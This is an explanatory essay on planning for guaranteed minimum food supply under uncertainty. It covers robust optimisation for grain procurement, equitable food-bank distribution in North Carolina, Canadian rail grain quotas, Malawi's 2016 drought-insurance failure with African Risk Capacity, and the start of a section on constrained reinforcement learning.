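The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, faced the same choice when its funding fell in 2025. It cut rations in some countries and the number of people it served in others. Cutting rations avoids having to rank hungry people, but if the full ration was only just enough to live on, everyone then gets too little. Serving fewer people keeps the ration adequate for those still on the list, but people's survival then depends on the list being accurate.

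## Food banks and freight: planning for the worst case

The hurricane planners began with a list of storms and a probability for each. A food bank that relies on volunteers, or a regulator writing rules for next year's harvest, often has only a rough range for each uncertain quantity. Robust optimisation needs only those ranges. The cost of a robust plan depends heavily on how many quantities the planner assumes could hit their worst values at the same time.

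### From ranges to a plan

Suppose an agency orders 10 tonnes of grain from each of 100 suppliers, and each may deliver anything from 5 to 15 tonnes. Write $x_j$ for the order from supplier $j$ and $z_j$ for the supplier's deviation, which runs from $-1$ (half as much again as ordered) to $1$ (half the order). To promise $d$ tonnes, the agency needs

$$\sum_j x_j\,(1 - 0.5\,z_j) \ge d \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{U},$$

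where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set. This is an infinite list of constraints, one for each possible $z$. A robust counterpart is a finite set of constraints with the same meaning. The planner obtains it by finding the worst $z$ for any given orders and requiring the promise to hold there.

Soyster's 1973 paper, which began the field, requires a plan to work even if every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once. Here, that means all 100 suppliers deliver only half of what was ordered. The counterpart is then $\sum_j 0.5\,x_j \ge d$, so the agency has to order 2,000 tonnes to guarantee 1,000.

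Bertsimas and Sim, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), set a budget $\Gamma$ for how many quantities can go fully wrong. (It has nothing to do with the risk budget in the previous section.) The most the agency can lose is now

$$\max\Big\{\sum_j 0.5\,x_j z_j : 0 \le z_j \le 1,\ \sum_j z_j \le \Gamma\Big\}.$$

By the duality theorem of linear programming, this equals

$$\min\Big\{\Gamma u + \sum_j r_j : u + r_j \ge 0.5\,x_j,\ u \ge 0,\ r_j \ge 0\Big\}.$$

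For any $u$ and $r$ that satisfy the conditions in the second formula, $\Gamma u + \sum_j r_j$ is at least as large as the worst loss. The agency therefore only has to find one such choice for which total orders minus this sum is at least $d$. This takes 101 extra variables and linear constraints, and it covers every outcome in the set. If every order is 10 tonnes, $u = 5$ and $r_j = 0$ satisfy the conditions and give the worst loss, $5\Gamma$ tonnes.

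The agency still has to choose $\Gamma$. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the $n$ deviations are independent, bounded and symmetric around zero, the plan fails with probability at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right).$$

With equal orders the argument is short. The plan fails only if the deviations add up to more than $\Gamma$. For any $\theta > 0$, the quantity $e^{\theta(\sum z_j - \Gamma)}$ is above 1 whenever that happens and is never negative, so its average is at least the probability of failure. Independence turns the average of the product $\prod_j e^{\theta z_j}$ into a product of averages, and symmetry keeps each of those at or below $e^{\theta^2/2}$. So

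$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_j z_j > \Gamma\Big) \le e^{-\theta\Gamma + n\theta^2/2},$$

and the best choice, $\theta = \Gamma/n$, gives the bound.

For 95% reliability with 100 suppliers, $\Gamma = \sqrt{200 \ln 20}$, or about 24.5. An order of 1,000 tonnes then guarantees 878 tonnes, so the agency can promise 1,000 by ordering 14% more instead of 100% more. The required budget grows with the square root of the number of suppliers, from 7.7 for 10 suppliers to 245 for 10,000. With five suppliers, the required budget is more than five, so the agency has to use Soyster's plan.

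The bound is also conservative. If each supplier independently delivered either 5 or 15 tonnes with equal probability, the plan would fail only about 0.6% of the time, and a budget of 16 would be enough for 95% reliability.

If deliveries are spread evenly over their range, the suppliers who fall short together lose more than the budgeted 24.5 full deviations in over half of all years. The promise usually still holds because other suppliers deliver extra. The promise therefore depends on the agency being able to send one supplier's surplus to people who were waiting for another's delivery.

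### When the same drought hits every supplier

If all 100 suppliers depend on the same weather, their deviations aren't independent. Suppose a drought takes each supplier only a quarter of the way to its worst case, so that it delivers 8.75 tonnes instead of 10. The combined shortfall equals 25 full deviations, which breaks the guarantee. If such a drought comes one year in five, the "95% reliable" plan fails at least one year in five.

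Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021), in *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, derive a version of the bound that doesn't need independence. For this kind of budget it is $\exp(-\Gamma^2/2n^2)$. With a budget of 24.5 failures among 100 suppliers, the planner knows only that the probability that the plan fails is at most 97%. Getting the bound down to 5% would take a budget of 245 failures, which is more than the number of suppliers, so the planner would have to plan for all of them to fail.

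An agency that knows about the drought can do better by representing it separately in the set. Suppose each supplier may lose up to 5 tonnes, with up to 2 from shared weather and up to 3 from its own problems. The agency covers the shared loss in full and applies the budget of 24.5 only to the suppliers' individual losses.

| Protection against | Tonnes guaranteed per 1,000 ordered | Extra orders needed to promise 1,000 |
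|---|---|---|
| 24.5 separate failures (95% if independent) | 878 | 14% |
| 30.3 separate failures (99% if independent) | 848 | 18% |
| The drought and 24.5 separate failures | 727 | 38% |
| Every supplier at its worst | 500 | 100% |

### A food bank that must treat counties equally

The Food Bank of Central and Eastern North Carolina passes donated food to pantries, soup kitchens and churches in 34 counties. Feeding America, the national network it belongs to, requires it to divide this food as equally as possible among people in poverty, but sets no fixed number of pounds per person. In *Robust optimization approaches for the equitable and effective distribution of donated food* (2018), Sengul Orgut, Ivy and colleagues worked with the food bank on how to divide the food equally when it doesn't know how much each county can handle.

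Supply and need vary, and the researchers found that capacity does too. Local agencies are often small and depend on volunteers, according to NC State's *Research Improves Food Bank Effectiveness, Equity*, and some have less refrigeration or transport than others. Food beyond what a county can hand out in time goes to waste.

Let $D_j$ be the number of people in poverty in county $j$, $C_j$ the pounds of food it can handle, $N$ the total number of people in poverty and $S$ the supply. If everyone must get the same amount, no one can get more than the county with the lowest $C_j/D_j$ can give its own residents. The most the food bank can ship is

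$$\min\Big\{S,\ N \min_j \frac{C_j}{D_j}\Big\}.$$

Suppose three counties have equal need and capacities of 50, 100 and 150 tonnes, and the supply is 300 tonnes. Equal shares limit every county to the 50 tonnes that the weakest can handle, so half the food stays in the warehouse. The people in the weakest county gain nothing, since they get 50 tonnes either way.

In her 2015 dissertation, *Modeling for the Equitable and Effective Distribution of Food Donations*, which contains earlier versions of the models, Sengul Orgut measured the effect with the food bank's data. In January 2009 the food bank had 1,277,363 pounds of donated dry goods to distribute. Orgut estimated each county's capacity from the larger monthly shipments it had received that year. Strictly equal shares would have left 190,800 pounds, or 15%, undistributed.

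That does not yet account for uncertainty. To include it, Sengul Orgut let each county's capacity fall below the estimate by up to a given percentage. Bertsimas and Sim's budget was a poor fit because it limits the number of shortfalls within one constraint, while here each county has its own constraint with a single uncertain number. Even a limit on how many counties can fall short would not help. Under strict equality, a shortfall in one county can lower every county's share, so planning for a shortfall in any one county lowers that share as much as planning for shortfalls in all 34.

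The dissertation instead puts a price on robustness, namely how many pounds the food bank would leave unshipped to protect itself fully against a drop in one county's capacity. Many counties have room to spare and cost nothing to protect. The weakest ones are expensive, and full protection for all 34 against a 10% drop requires a price of about 109,000 pounds per county. The 2018 article drops the price and has the food bank set the level of robustness directly. Full protection has these consequences, by the formula above:

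| Capacity may fall by | Food shipped (pounds) | Share of supply left undistributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,087,000 | 15% |
| 10% | 978,000 | 23% |
| 50% | 543,000 | 57% |
| 90% | 109,000 | 91% |

Every row satisfies the equality rule, but so would a plan that shipped nothing. A promise of equal shares must therefore be paired with a minimum amount per person, because otherwise the safest way to keep the promise is to hand out less food.

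Sengul Orgut defends caution on the grounds that underestimating a county's capacity does less harm than overestimating it. An overestimate wastes food and makes shares unequal, whereas food left over from an underestimate can be distributed in a later month. This argument is reasonable for tinned food when the margin is small, but much less so for food that spoils or when half the supply is held back.

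Relaxing equality a little does far more good. If each county's share of the food may differ from its share of the need by up to half a percentage point, the food bank can ship everything, but nearly every county reaches that limit and the differences add up to about 16 percentage points. The second model caps the sum of the differences instead. With a cap of 2.4 points, the food bank can still ship everything, and 25 of the 34 counties get shares that exactly match their need. Half of the 2.4 points are gains and half are losses, so 1.2% of the food, about 15,000 pounds, goes to different counties than it would under strict equality, and this lets the food bank ship another 190,800 pounds.

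The people who get less than their equal share live in counties with little capacity relative to their need, such as Wilson, Wayne and Granville. Wilson's share of the food is 0.49 percentage points below its share of the need. More capacity in these counties would help them more than either rule. Under strict equality, each extra pound of capacity in the county with the least capacity relative to its need lets the food bank ship $N/D_j$ more pounds in total, where $N$ is the total need and $D_j$ is that county's need. For a county with 3% of the need, that is about 33 pounds, until another county has the least capacity relative to its need.

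### Minimum quotas on the railway

In the winter of 2013–14, Canadian farmers had a record grain harvest and couldn't get it onto trains. Oil producers paid much more for the space, the weather slowed the railways, and about 18 million tonnes of grain stayed in elevators and on farms. Parliament then passed a law requiring the two largest railways to each carry at least 500,000 tonnes of grain a week.

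*Designing an Adaptive Robust and Evolutionary-Game Framework for Minimum Shipment Quotas* (Mirzaee, Keyvandarian and Samarghandi, 2026) models such quotas for crude oil, corn, barley and oats. The quotas guarantee that each commodity's producers can ship a minimum volume, and consumers benefit only indirectly. The regulator sets the quotas before anyone knows the size of the harvest. The railway then meets the quotas first and gives the remaining space to whatever freight pays best.

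This is a problem with recourse. If $L$ is the list of quotas, $D$ the volumes that turn up, $\Phi(L, D)$ the highest social value of shipments once $D$ is known, and $K(L)$ the cost of enforcement, the regulator solves

$$\max_L\ \Big[\min_{D \in \mathcal{U}} \Phi(L, D) - K(L)\Big].$$

Such problems are usually hard because the worst $D$ depends on $L$, but here the worst $D$ is the same for every $L$. A larger volume of any commodity never lowers $\Phi$, since the railway can leave the extra behind. The uncertainty set is a box, so each volume has a range and every combination is possible. The worst outcome is therefore always the corner of the box where all four volumes are at their lower limits, and the regulator can plan for that single outcome as if it were certain. The freedom to adapt later then adds nothing, as Mirzaee and colleagues acknowledge, and the model reduces to Soyster's.

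They assume that the lower limit is 10% below normal for every commodity. With rail capacity of 650 million bushels a year, the results are as follows, in millions of bushels:

| Commodity | Available in the worst case | Shipped without quotas | Shipped with quotas | With quotas, if rail capacity falls to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | 115.4 | 115.4 | 115.4 | 115.4 |
| Corn | 396.8 | 396.8 | 286.6 | 36.6 |
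| Barley | 396.8 | 137.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Oats | 248.0 | 0 | 248.0 | 248.0 |

Only oats get a quota, because they are the only commodity that could not secure rail space even at the highest price a producer would rationally offer. The space for oats comes from corn and barley. Oil producers keep their space by paying more, and if the railway loses capacity, corn growers bear the whole loss.

The reported rise in social value, from C\$65 million to C\$288 million, comes mostly from an assumption. Mirzaee and colleagues assume that a shipped bushel of oats is worth C\$1 to society and a bushel of anything else 10 cents. The gain is the 90-cent difference times 248 million bushels. The private costs may also be far too low, because the model uses a price of 11 cents for a 32-pound bushel of oats, which looks like a price per pound. If the transport cost is also per pound, the railway's loss on carrying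 oats is about 32 times the C\$29 million in the model.

Planning for a poor harvest also lowers the quota, because a quota can't exceed what farmers are sure to have. In the village of the opening section, by contrast, planning for a worse case meant a bigger reserve. The oat quota is 248 million bushels, although a normal crop is 275.6 million, so in a normal year the railway has no reason to carry the other 27.6 million. A quota written as a share of the actual crop would avoid this.

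Because all four volumes shrink by the same percentage, the study doesn't cover a year in which oats fail and corn doesn't, or the reverse. Shipments don't all shrink by that percentage, though. The 10% shortfall raises corn shipments from 246 million bushels in a normal year to 287 million, because a smaller oat quota leaves more room on the trains, while barley growers get nothing in either case.

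The set also leaves out years like the one that led to the law, when there was a record crop and too few trains. The worst case in the model is a small crop with normal rail capacity, and a 30% crop shortfall leaves part of that capacity unused. The study varies rail capacity in separate runs, but the quotas are not robust to that variation.

The plan also fails because of how producers bid. The regulator decides which producers need a quota based on the highest price each could offer, but in the simulated market they offer much less. If transport costs fall by a quarter, oat producers appear able to pay for shipping, so the regulator drops their quota, and the railway still carries no oats. Even a 1% fall would be enough for the regulator to drop the quota. Barley doesn't qualify for one even before costs fall. When Mirzaee and colleagues raised barley's social value to equal that of oats,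 the robust plan counted on 397 million bushels of barley moving without a quota, but none moved.

The model also differs from the actual law by setting a separate quota for each grain, while the law sets one quota for all grain together. In the model, the trains carry 534.6 million bushels of grain with or without the oat quota, so a combined quota of that size would change nothing and oats would stay on the farm.

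### Who pays for the caution

A common objection to worst-case plans is that they cost too much and use up resources that other people need. The agency that insures against every supplier failing buys about 860 tonnes more than the one that uses a budget of 24.5, and the grain or money it holds for this can't feed anyone else this year. At the food bank, this caution leaves less for the same people the promise was meant to protect.

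Defenders of worst-case planning reply that the alternative may be a made-up probability. De Moor, Wagenaar and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Approach to Food Aid Supply Chains*, point out that stochastic programming assumes a known distribution, while aid agencies have too little good data on needs, local prices and port delays to know one. Mirzaee and colleagues say much the same about regulators whose markets are changing. This is a good objection to a 99% guarantee based on a few years of records. A pantry manager may also be able to say how much food the pantry could take in a bad month without knowing how likely a bad month is.

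The reply supports working with ranges, but it gives no basis for choosing how wide they should be or whether to assume that everything fails at once. An unsupported range can distort a plan as badly as an unsupported probability. The railway study's 10% is an assumption, and the food bank's shipments fall from 978,000 pounds to 109,000 as the assumed drop in capacity rises from 10% to 90%.

Much of the excess cost comes from box uncertainty sets, and planners can often avoid it without knowing any probabilities. They usually know which problems suppliers share, such as drought or a closed port, and which are separate. In the grain example, using that knowledge cuts the extra orders from 100% to 38%. But planners can't get the 95% guarantee without some probabilities, since the budget of 24.5 still assumes that the suppliers' separate problems are independent and symmetric. A planner who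 trusts a few facts about the distribution, such as its mean, can use a distributionally robust constraint instead, though that guarantee depends on those facts being correct.

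## Malawi's drought insurance: a guarantee that rested on a wrong model

A grain reserve feeds people even if the planner has misunderstood the weather, but drought insurance pays only when a formula indicates a drought. In 2015 the government of Malawi bought such a policy for $4.7 million from African Risk Capacity (ARC), the African Union's insurance pool. A severe drought followed and more than 6.5 million people needed food, but the policy at first paid nothing because the formula was based on a kind of maize that many farmers no longer grew.

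### From rainfall to a payout

African Risk Capacity's *Africa RiskView End of Season Report* (2021) describes how ARC's model, Africa RiskView, works. The model starts with satellite estimates of rainfall in each place. For every ten-day period, it compares the water available to a reference crop with what the crop needs at that stage of growth, and by harvest time these comparisons give a score for the season. Where the score is below a benchmark taken from recent years, the model uses data on people's vulnerability to estimate how many the drought affects. It then multiplies that number by a cost per person.

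Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, gives the terms of Malawi's policy. It paid once the modelled cost $C$ passed $58.58 million, which corresponded to 1.39 million people at about $42 each. Above that, by Reeves's calculation, it covered about 27% of the excess, up to a limit of $30 million. In millions of dollars, the payout was

$$\min\big\{30,\ 0.27\,[C - 58.58]_+\big\}.$$

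The limit applied once the modelled cost reached about $170 million, or 4 million people. Payouts were expected about one year in five, according to the operational plan.

### Twenty thousand people or six and a half million

Malawi's 2015 harvest had been poor, and relief had almost emptied the national grain reserve. The next season brought a record El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often causes drought in southern Africa. The president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May, officials working with UN agencies found that 6.5 million of Malawi's 17 million people needed food aid.

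Africa RiskView put the number at 20,594. It placed all of them in two central districts, although the south was worst hit.

The model assumed that farmers planted maize that ripens in 120 to 140 days. Researchers at a university in Lilongwe found that about 60% of the maize planted was a hybrid that ripens in 90 days. If a dry spell comes when this hybrid most needs water, it ripens before later rain can make up for the damage. With the right maize in the model, the estimated number of people affected by the same season's rainfall rose to 2 million, almost a hundred times the original estimate.

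In November 2016, ARC announced that it would pay $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, although Malawi's plan had counted on a payout in May 2016 and food distribution by August. The payout covered 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response.

Better information about maize would have closed only a small part of that gap. If the model had counted all 6.5 million people, the modelled cost would have been about $274 million and Malawi would have received the maximum of $30 million. The model's errors therefore reduced the payout by about $22 million and delayed it by eight months. The other $365 million of the gap was never insured.

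In July 2016 the government was still looking for $304 million of the $395 million. The World Food Programme bought some maize and charities helped, but households bore much of the burden. Maize prices had already risen more than 60% above their three-year average for the season, which hurt everyone who had to buy food, including many farmers. Women in two districts told Reeves that some of them had turned to sex work to feed their children, and that luckier ones had found work on estates. In Nsanje, the district hit hardest, the drought emptied the village savings groups and left many women deep in debt.

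### ActionAid's criticism and ARC's reply

ActionAid called the policy an experiment that had failed Malawi. African Risk Capacity (ARC) replied that Africa RiskView had worked as designed once it had accurate data. ARC had noticed the discrepancy, commissioned a household survey to explain it, and corrected the crop assumed in the model. It denied that the payout was a gift or the result of bargaining, and said the policy was never meant to cover the whole response. It estimated that the payout would help 810,000 people, which comes to $10 each.

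The reply is fair about the survey and the limited purpose of the cover, but less convincing about the contract. Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated* reports that ARC had to issue an amended policy before it could pay. The insurer's members, including the German and British backers, had to approve the change. Malawi had no right to the money under the policy it had originally bought. This kind of insurance is attractive mainly because payment follows automatically from the weather, but here it depended on the other members' consent.

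ARC also says that the corrected estimate of 2 million matched the drought's impact on the ground, but that is less than a third of 6.5 million. Part of the difference is deliberate. The model is meant to isolate the effect of the current season's rain, so it leaves out people made hungry by higher food prices or the previous year's losses. As Reeves points out, this makes the policy least useful when people are already weak from an earlier shock.

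The benchmark was also a problem. It was the median of the previous five seasons, most of which had been dry, so 2015/16 looked unusually dry in only two districts. The model also assumed that maize would start growing after 20 millimetres of rain in ten days, even if a dry spell followed immediately. According to Reeves, an internal ARC presentation called the result a "perfect storm" in which all the inaccuracies skewed the result in the same direction.

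ActionAid also objected more broadly that insurance is a poor way to pay for frequent droughts. It cites a cost-benefit study by Clarke and Hill, done at ARC's request. The study found that if a dollar of payout costs $1.50 in premiums, a country insured against anything more frequent than a one-in-six-year event would do better to receive the premiums directly. Malawi had insured against a one-in-five-year event.

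ARC answers that many governments have too many urgent needs to leave money in a rainy-day fund. A new fund also starts nearly empty. Saving Malawi's premium each year would have built up $4.7 million after one year and $23.5 million after five, whereas the insurance could pay $30 million in the first year. Insurance therefore has an advantage when the drought comes early, provided the drought triggers a payout.

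### Basis risk

Insurers and GFDRR, a World Bank disaster fund, use the term "basis risk" for the mismatch between a buyer's actual loss and the payout. For a guaranteed minimum, the part that matters is the chance that a buyer has a loss but gets no payout.

Suppose a village needs 100 tonnes of grain a year. It harvests 112 tonnes in eight years out of ten and 72 tonnes in the other two, when there is a drought. An insurer offers to pay the value of 40 tonnes whenever a rainfall index falls below a trigger, which happens in two years out of ten. The average payout is therefore 8 tonnes a year. The insurer charges $1.50 per dollar of average payout, so the premium is worth 12 tonnes a year. In a normal year, the village has 100 tonnes left after paying the premium. In a drought it has 60 tonnes left, and the payout raises that to 100.

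| | Chance of falling short in a year | Shortfall in such a year (t) | Average shortfall (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 20% | 28 | 5.6 |
| Index catches every drought | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Index catches three droughts in four | 5% | 40 | 2.0 |
| Index unrelated to drought | 16% | 40 | 6.4 |

When the index misses a drought, the village is 40 tonnes short instead of 28, because it has also paid the premium. Insurance can therefore make the worst year worse even if it makes shortages rarer. In this example, it raises the average shortfall if the index catches fewer than 30% of droughts.

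Malawi had experienced basis risk before. In an earlier four-year scheme, it bought contracts tied to a national average of drought conditions. The contracts never paid out despite several droughts, because good rain in one part of the country always offset dry weather in another. For the ARC policy, officials wanted separate cover for different regions but didn't get it.

### Why a higher stated probability would not have helped

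Let $L$ be the real loss, $M$ the loss according to the model, and $m$ the trigger. The policy's "one year in five" was a statement about the model:

$$\mathbb{P}(M \ge m) = 0.2.$$

Malawi needed a high value of $\mathbb{P}(M \ge m \mid L \text{ is large})$, the probability that the policy pays when people are hungry. Cover that pays more often has a lower threshold $m$, but it doesn't bring $M$ any closer to $L$.

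With 20,594 people at $42 each, the modelled cost in 2016 was less than $0.9 million. Even with a trigger of zero, a payout of 27% of that would have been about $230,000. A trigger low enough to pay in 2016 would also have paid in almost every good year, so Malawi would have been paying for small annual payouts that had little to do with hunger. In 2020/21 rainfall was 168% of normal and forecasters expected production 42% above its five-year average, yet a later version of the model still put the number of people affected by drought at 80,000. Its estimate was higher than that in 16 of the 20 seasons from 2001/02.

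### Guarding against a wrong distribution

The formal remedy for doubtful probabilities is the distributionally robust chance constraint from the opening section. The family of distributions it covers determines which errors in the planner's probabilities it protects against.

A common choice is to fix some moments of the distribution, usually the mean and the variance, and allow it any shape. Suppose a district needs 100 tonnes and its harvest $H$ has a mean $\mu$ of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10. How large a reserve $t$ does the district need if nothing else is known about the harvest?

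Write $X = \mu - H$ for the amount by which the harvest falls below average. It has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For any $u \ge 0$, whenever $X$ is at least $t$, $(X+u)^2$ is at least $(t+u)^2$. The average of $(X+u)^2$ is $\sigma^2 + u^2$, so

$$\mathbb{P}(X \ge t) \le \frac{\sigma^2 + u^2}{(t+u)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $u = \sigma^2/t$, which gives the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's:

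$$\mathbb{P}(X \ge t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}.$$

Setting this equal to the permitted failure probability $\varepsilon$ gives the reserve, with the same safety margin as in the heating oil example:

$$t = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}.$$

At 95% reliability the square root is $\sqrt{19}$, or 4.36, so the district needs a margin of 43.6 tonnes. If the harvest were normally distributed, the margin would be 1.645 standard deviations, or 16.4 tonnes.

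No smaller margin is safe for the whole family. The bound is exact for a climate in which the harvest is 102.3 tonnes in 19 years out of 20 and 56.4 tonnes in the twentieth. Such a climate is peculiar, but it has the right mean and variance. A planner who can rule out peculiar shapes needs less:

| What the planner assumes besides the mean and variance | Margin for 95% (standard deviations) | Margin for 99% |
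|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.645 | 2.33 |
| Symmetric, with a single peak | 2.11 | 4.71 |
| A single peak | 2.81 | 6.59 |
| Symmetric | 3.16 | 7.07 |
| Nothing | 4.36 | 9.95 |

The mean and variance are estimates. If the true mean might be as low as 95 and the standard deviation as high as 12, the district has to cover the worst combination, which takes $5 + 4.36 \times 12$, or about 57 tonnes.

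The other common choice is a family of distributions close to the historical record. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures closeness by comparing the probabilities of the same outcomes, so the planner can give bad years more weight but can't add a harvest that isn't in the record. Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the recorded harvests would have to shift to match the other distribution, which allows the family to include harvests that were never recorded.

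The village council in the opening section had ten equally likely harvests, of which the worst were 70 and 35 tonnes, and it needed a reserve of 30 tonnes for 90% reliability. Suppose it now wants that reliability for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance of 1 tonne. The 35-tonne harvest already accounts for the permitted 10% chance of a shortfall, so the old reserve would fail if the 70-tonne harvest could be even slightly smaller. The council must therefore cover the 35-tonne harvest too. Because that harvest has a probability of 10%, lowering it by 10 tonnes uses the whole distance of 1 tonne. The council has to prepare for a harvest of 25 tonnes, which takes a reserve of 75 tonnes.

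A longer record justifies a smaller distance, but only if future harvests follow the same distribution as past ones.

### Why this fails when the model measures the wrong thing

None of these families would have changed the outcome in 2016. Even if a planner had allowed for every possible distribution of rainfall, the original policy would have paid nothing, because ARC calculated the payout from the rain that had fallen that season, not from a probability. For the same rain, the estimate of people affected was 20,594 if the maize was of one kind and 2 million if it was of another.

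Cape Town's choice of climate projection changed how much protection 99.5% offered, but the figure still described the city's water supply. Malawi's "one in five" was based on the water needs of a type of maize that many farmers had stopped planting. A larger grain reserve can make up for such a mistake by accident, since the grain is available whichever type of maize fails. Buying more insurance doesn't correct for a wrong index, because the extra cover also pays out only when the index triggers it.

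The planner could also treat the model's error as uncertain, by writing $L = M + E$ and including the error $E$ in the family, but the required margin grows quickly. If $M$ has a standard deviation of 10 tonnes and $E$ one of 20, and the two may move together, the standard deviation of $L$ can reach 30 tonnes. The Cantelli margin for 95% is then 131 tonnes, which is more than the 100 tonnes the district eats.

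It would also require a record of the model's errors, and in Malawi that record would have looked reassuring. African Risk Capacity describes how countries check Africa RiskView against past crises. Reeves reports that the organization's interim analysis of the Malawi case suggested the mistake may have arisen because the team focused on matching historic droughts rather than on what farmers were currently growing.

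A check on the ground is probably a better remedy. In the village example, an index that detects three droughts in four leaves people short in 5% of years. If a survey detects four-fifths of the missed droughts and triggers a payout, people are left short in only 1% of years. Reeves recommends a fund for such cases. Insurers dislike the idea because it lets people dispute payouts, and the German government, one of ARC's main backers, insisted in November 2016 that Malawi not set a precedent for negotiation.

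ARC has since begun to address this problem. In its response to an independent evaluation by the consultancy Oxford Policy Management, it agreed to adopt a standard process for basis risk, with checks on the ground and fallback settings for the drought model (African Risk Capacity, 2024). It also promised objective wording to define when the data have failed, so that using the fallback wouldn't depend on a negotiation.

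### Payouts since 2016

Malawi didn't renew its policy for 2016/17 but later returned to the pool. By 2020/21 its version of the model used 100-day and 120-day maize and a ten-year benchmark, and required some rain in the two ten-day periods after sowing. These changes address three of the faults found in 2016, although 100 days is still longer than the 90 days researchers had found.

The policy has since paid out after several droughts. African Risk Capacity (2022) announced a payout of $14.2 million in June 2022. After the El Niño drought of 2023/24, the government received $11.2 million, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million* (2024). It received another $3.4 million in July 2025. All three payouts came between June and early August, well before the hungriest months, so ARC has largely fixed the delay that affected the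 first payout.

The payouts are still small. In mid-2024, up to 4.2 million people were expected to face acute food insecurity (CGTN, 2024), so the payout came to about $2.70 per person. In 2025 the finance minister spoke of 5.7 million people at risk, according to The Nation, so that year's payout came to 60 cents per person. The model seems to have detected the second drought, since it estimated that up to 9 million people could be affected, so the payout was probably limited by how much cover the premiums bought. Donors paid the premiums in both years, so Malawi no longer risks its own money, but they could also have given that money to Malawi directly.

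### Paying before the harvest fails

From the 2023/24 season, ARC also piloted anticipatory insurance in Malawi and Zambia. It pays when the rains fail early in the season, so that farmers can replant or grow a winter crop. Despite the name, the trigger did not yet use seasonal forecasts. *Enabling Early Drought Response Through Anticipatory Insurance*, a case study from the Intra-ACP Disaster Risk Reduction Programme, reports that work to add them was under way.

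Paying out on forecasts would bring its own basis risk. *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* (Poole, Anand and colleagues, 2024) considers a drought that comes one year in five. With a perfect forecast, any trigger above a 20% chance of drought pays in exactly the right years. If the forecast always stays close to 20%, a 10% trigger pays far too often and an 80% trigger hardly ever pays.

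Their study evaluates the insurance in advance, using an economic model and interviews. They assume that a dollar of early action saves between one and two dollars in a drought, a range taken largely from studies of seed and fertiliser programmes. They find that the insurance is most useful to countries that couldn't otherwise get forecasts or pay for early action, and adds little for many of those that could. If the seeds arrive too late to plant, the benefits can fall below the costs. One option they raise is pausing development to speed up delivery.

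The first season triggered no payout. The second triggered $311,037, intended for drought-tolerant crops and winter planting for 3,255 households, according to African Risk Capacity's *Malawi Payout July 2025* (2025). But Luka's *Malawi Yet to Use US$311,000 ARC Payout* reports that the government held the money until the larger payout arrived. An agriculture official said the government would spend both payouts on maize purchases and cash transfers. ARC announced the two together on 25 July, after the main harvest. Money meant to save part of the season became ordinary relief after the kind of delay that Poole and colleagues had warned about.

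Malawi now has other sources of money for disasters. ARC's insurance arm runs a regional contingency fund, which paid $2.375 million after floods in December 2025, within seven business days of the government's request, according to Club of Mozambique's *Rapid flood response funding Malawi and Mozambique secure over USD 22.3 million*. In September 2026 the World Bank approved a $165.9 million grant for social protection, including cash transfers that can expand in a drought, according to The Rio Times' *Malawi Secures US$222M in World Bank Aid* (2026). ActionAid had argued in 2017 for funding such transfers instead of paying insurance premiums.

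Another El Niño may soon test these arrangements. Malawi24's *Malawi faces K324.8 billion El Niño funding gap* (2026) reports that the 2026/27 cereal harvest could fall by up to 30% and leave at least 4 million people in need. By mid-November, the government and its partners had raised a third of the money for the preparedness plan. The K324.8 billion gap is about $185 million at the exchange rate in The Nation's report on the 2025 payout, or roughly 13 times the largest payout Malawi has received from ARC.

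## AI controllers trained to keep a minimum supply

In reinforcement learning, software learns the operating rule by trial and error, whereas people wrote the formula that decided Malawi's payout. The software tries actions, such as releases from a dam, in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. The resulting rule, called a policy, determines what the software does next based on what it observes. As of October 2025, a learned policy decided the restocking of every product Alibaba sold on its consumer platform, according to *DeepStock* (2026).

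A policy trained only to cut costs has no reason to keep anyone supplied, so the floor has to enter the training somehow.

### A limit on the average episode

Training runs in episodes, each of which might be a simulated week or year. Let $R$ be the total reward in an episode and $Z$ the total shortfall. The standard way to add a floor is the constrained Markov decision process, which looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

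$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Z] \le d.$$

Most training methods turn the limit $d$ into a price $\lambda$ on each unit of shortfall. The software maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[Z] - d)$ and keeps adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda + \alpha(\bar Z - d)\big]_+,$$

where $\bar Z$ is the recent average shortfall and $\alpha$ is a small step. The price rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below. Leip and colleagues searched for their penalty on missing calories in much the same spirit.

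Suppose the limit on average shortfall is 5 units per episode. Policy A is 5 units short in every episode. Policy B is 500 units short in one episode out of 100 and has no shortfall in the rest. Both average 5, so both meet the limit. Training may well end at B, because with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of shortfall, preventing B's rare disaster reduces the average penalty by only $5\lambda$ per episode, the same as preventing A's small, constant shortfall. If the small shortfall can be prevented with less loss of reward, the software prevents that one. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) points out that the best policy under an average limit can even combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time.

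### Limits on the worst episodes

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) replaces the constraint on the average with a chance constraint or a CVaR limit on the episode's total, and derives how training should adjust the policy to meet either one.

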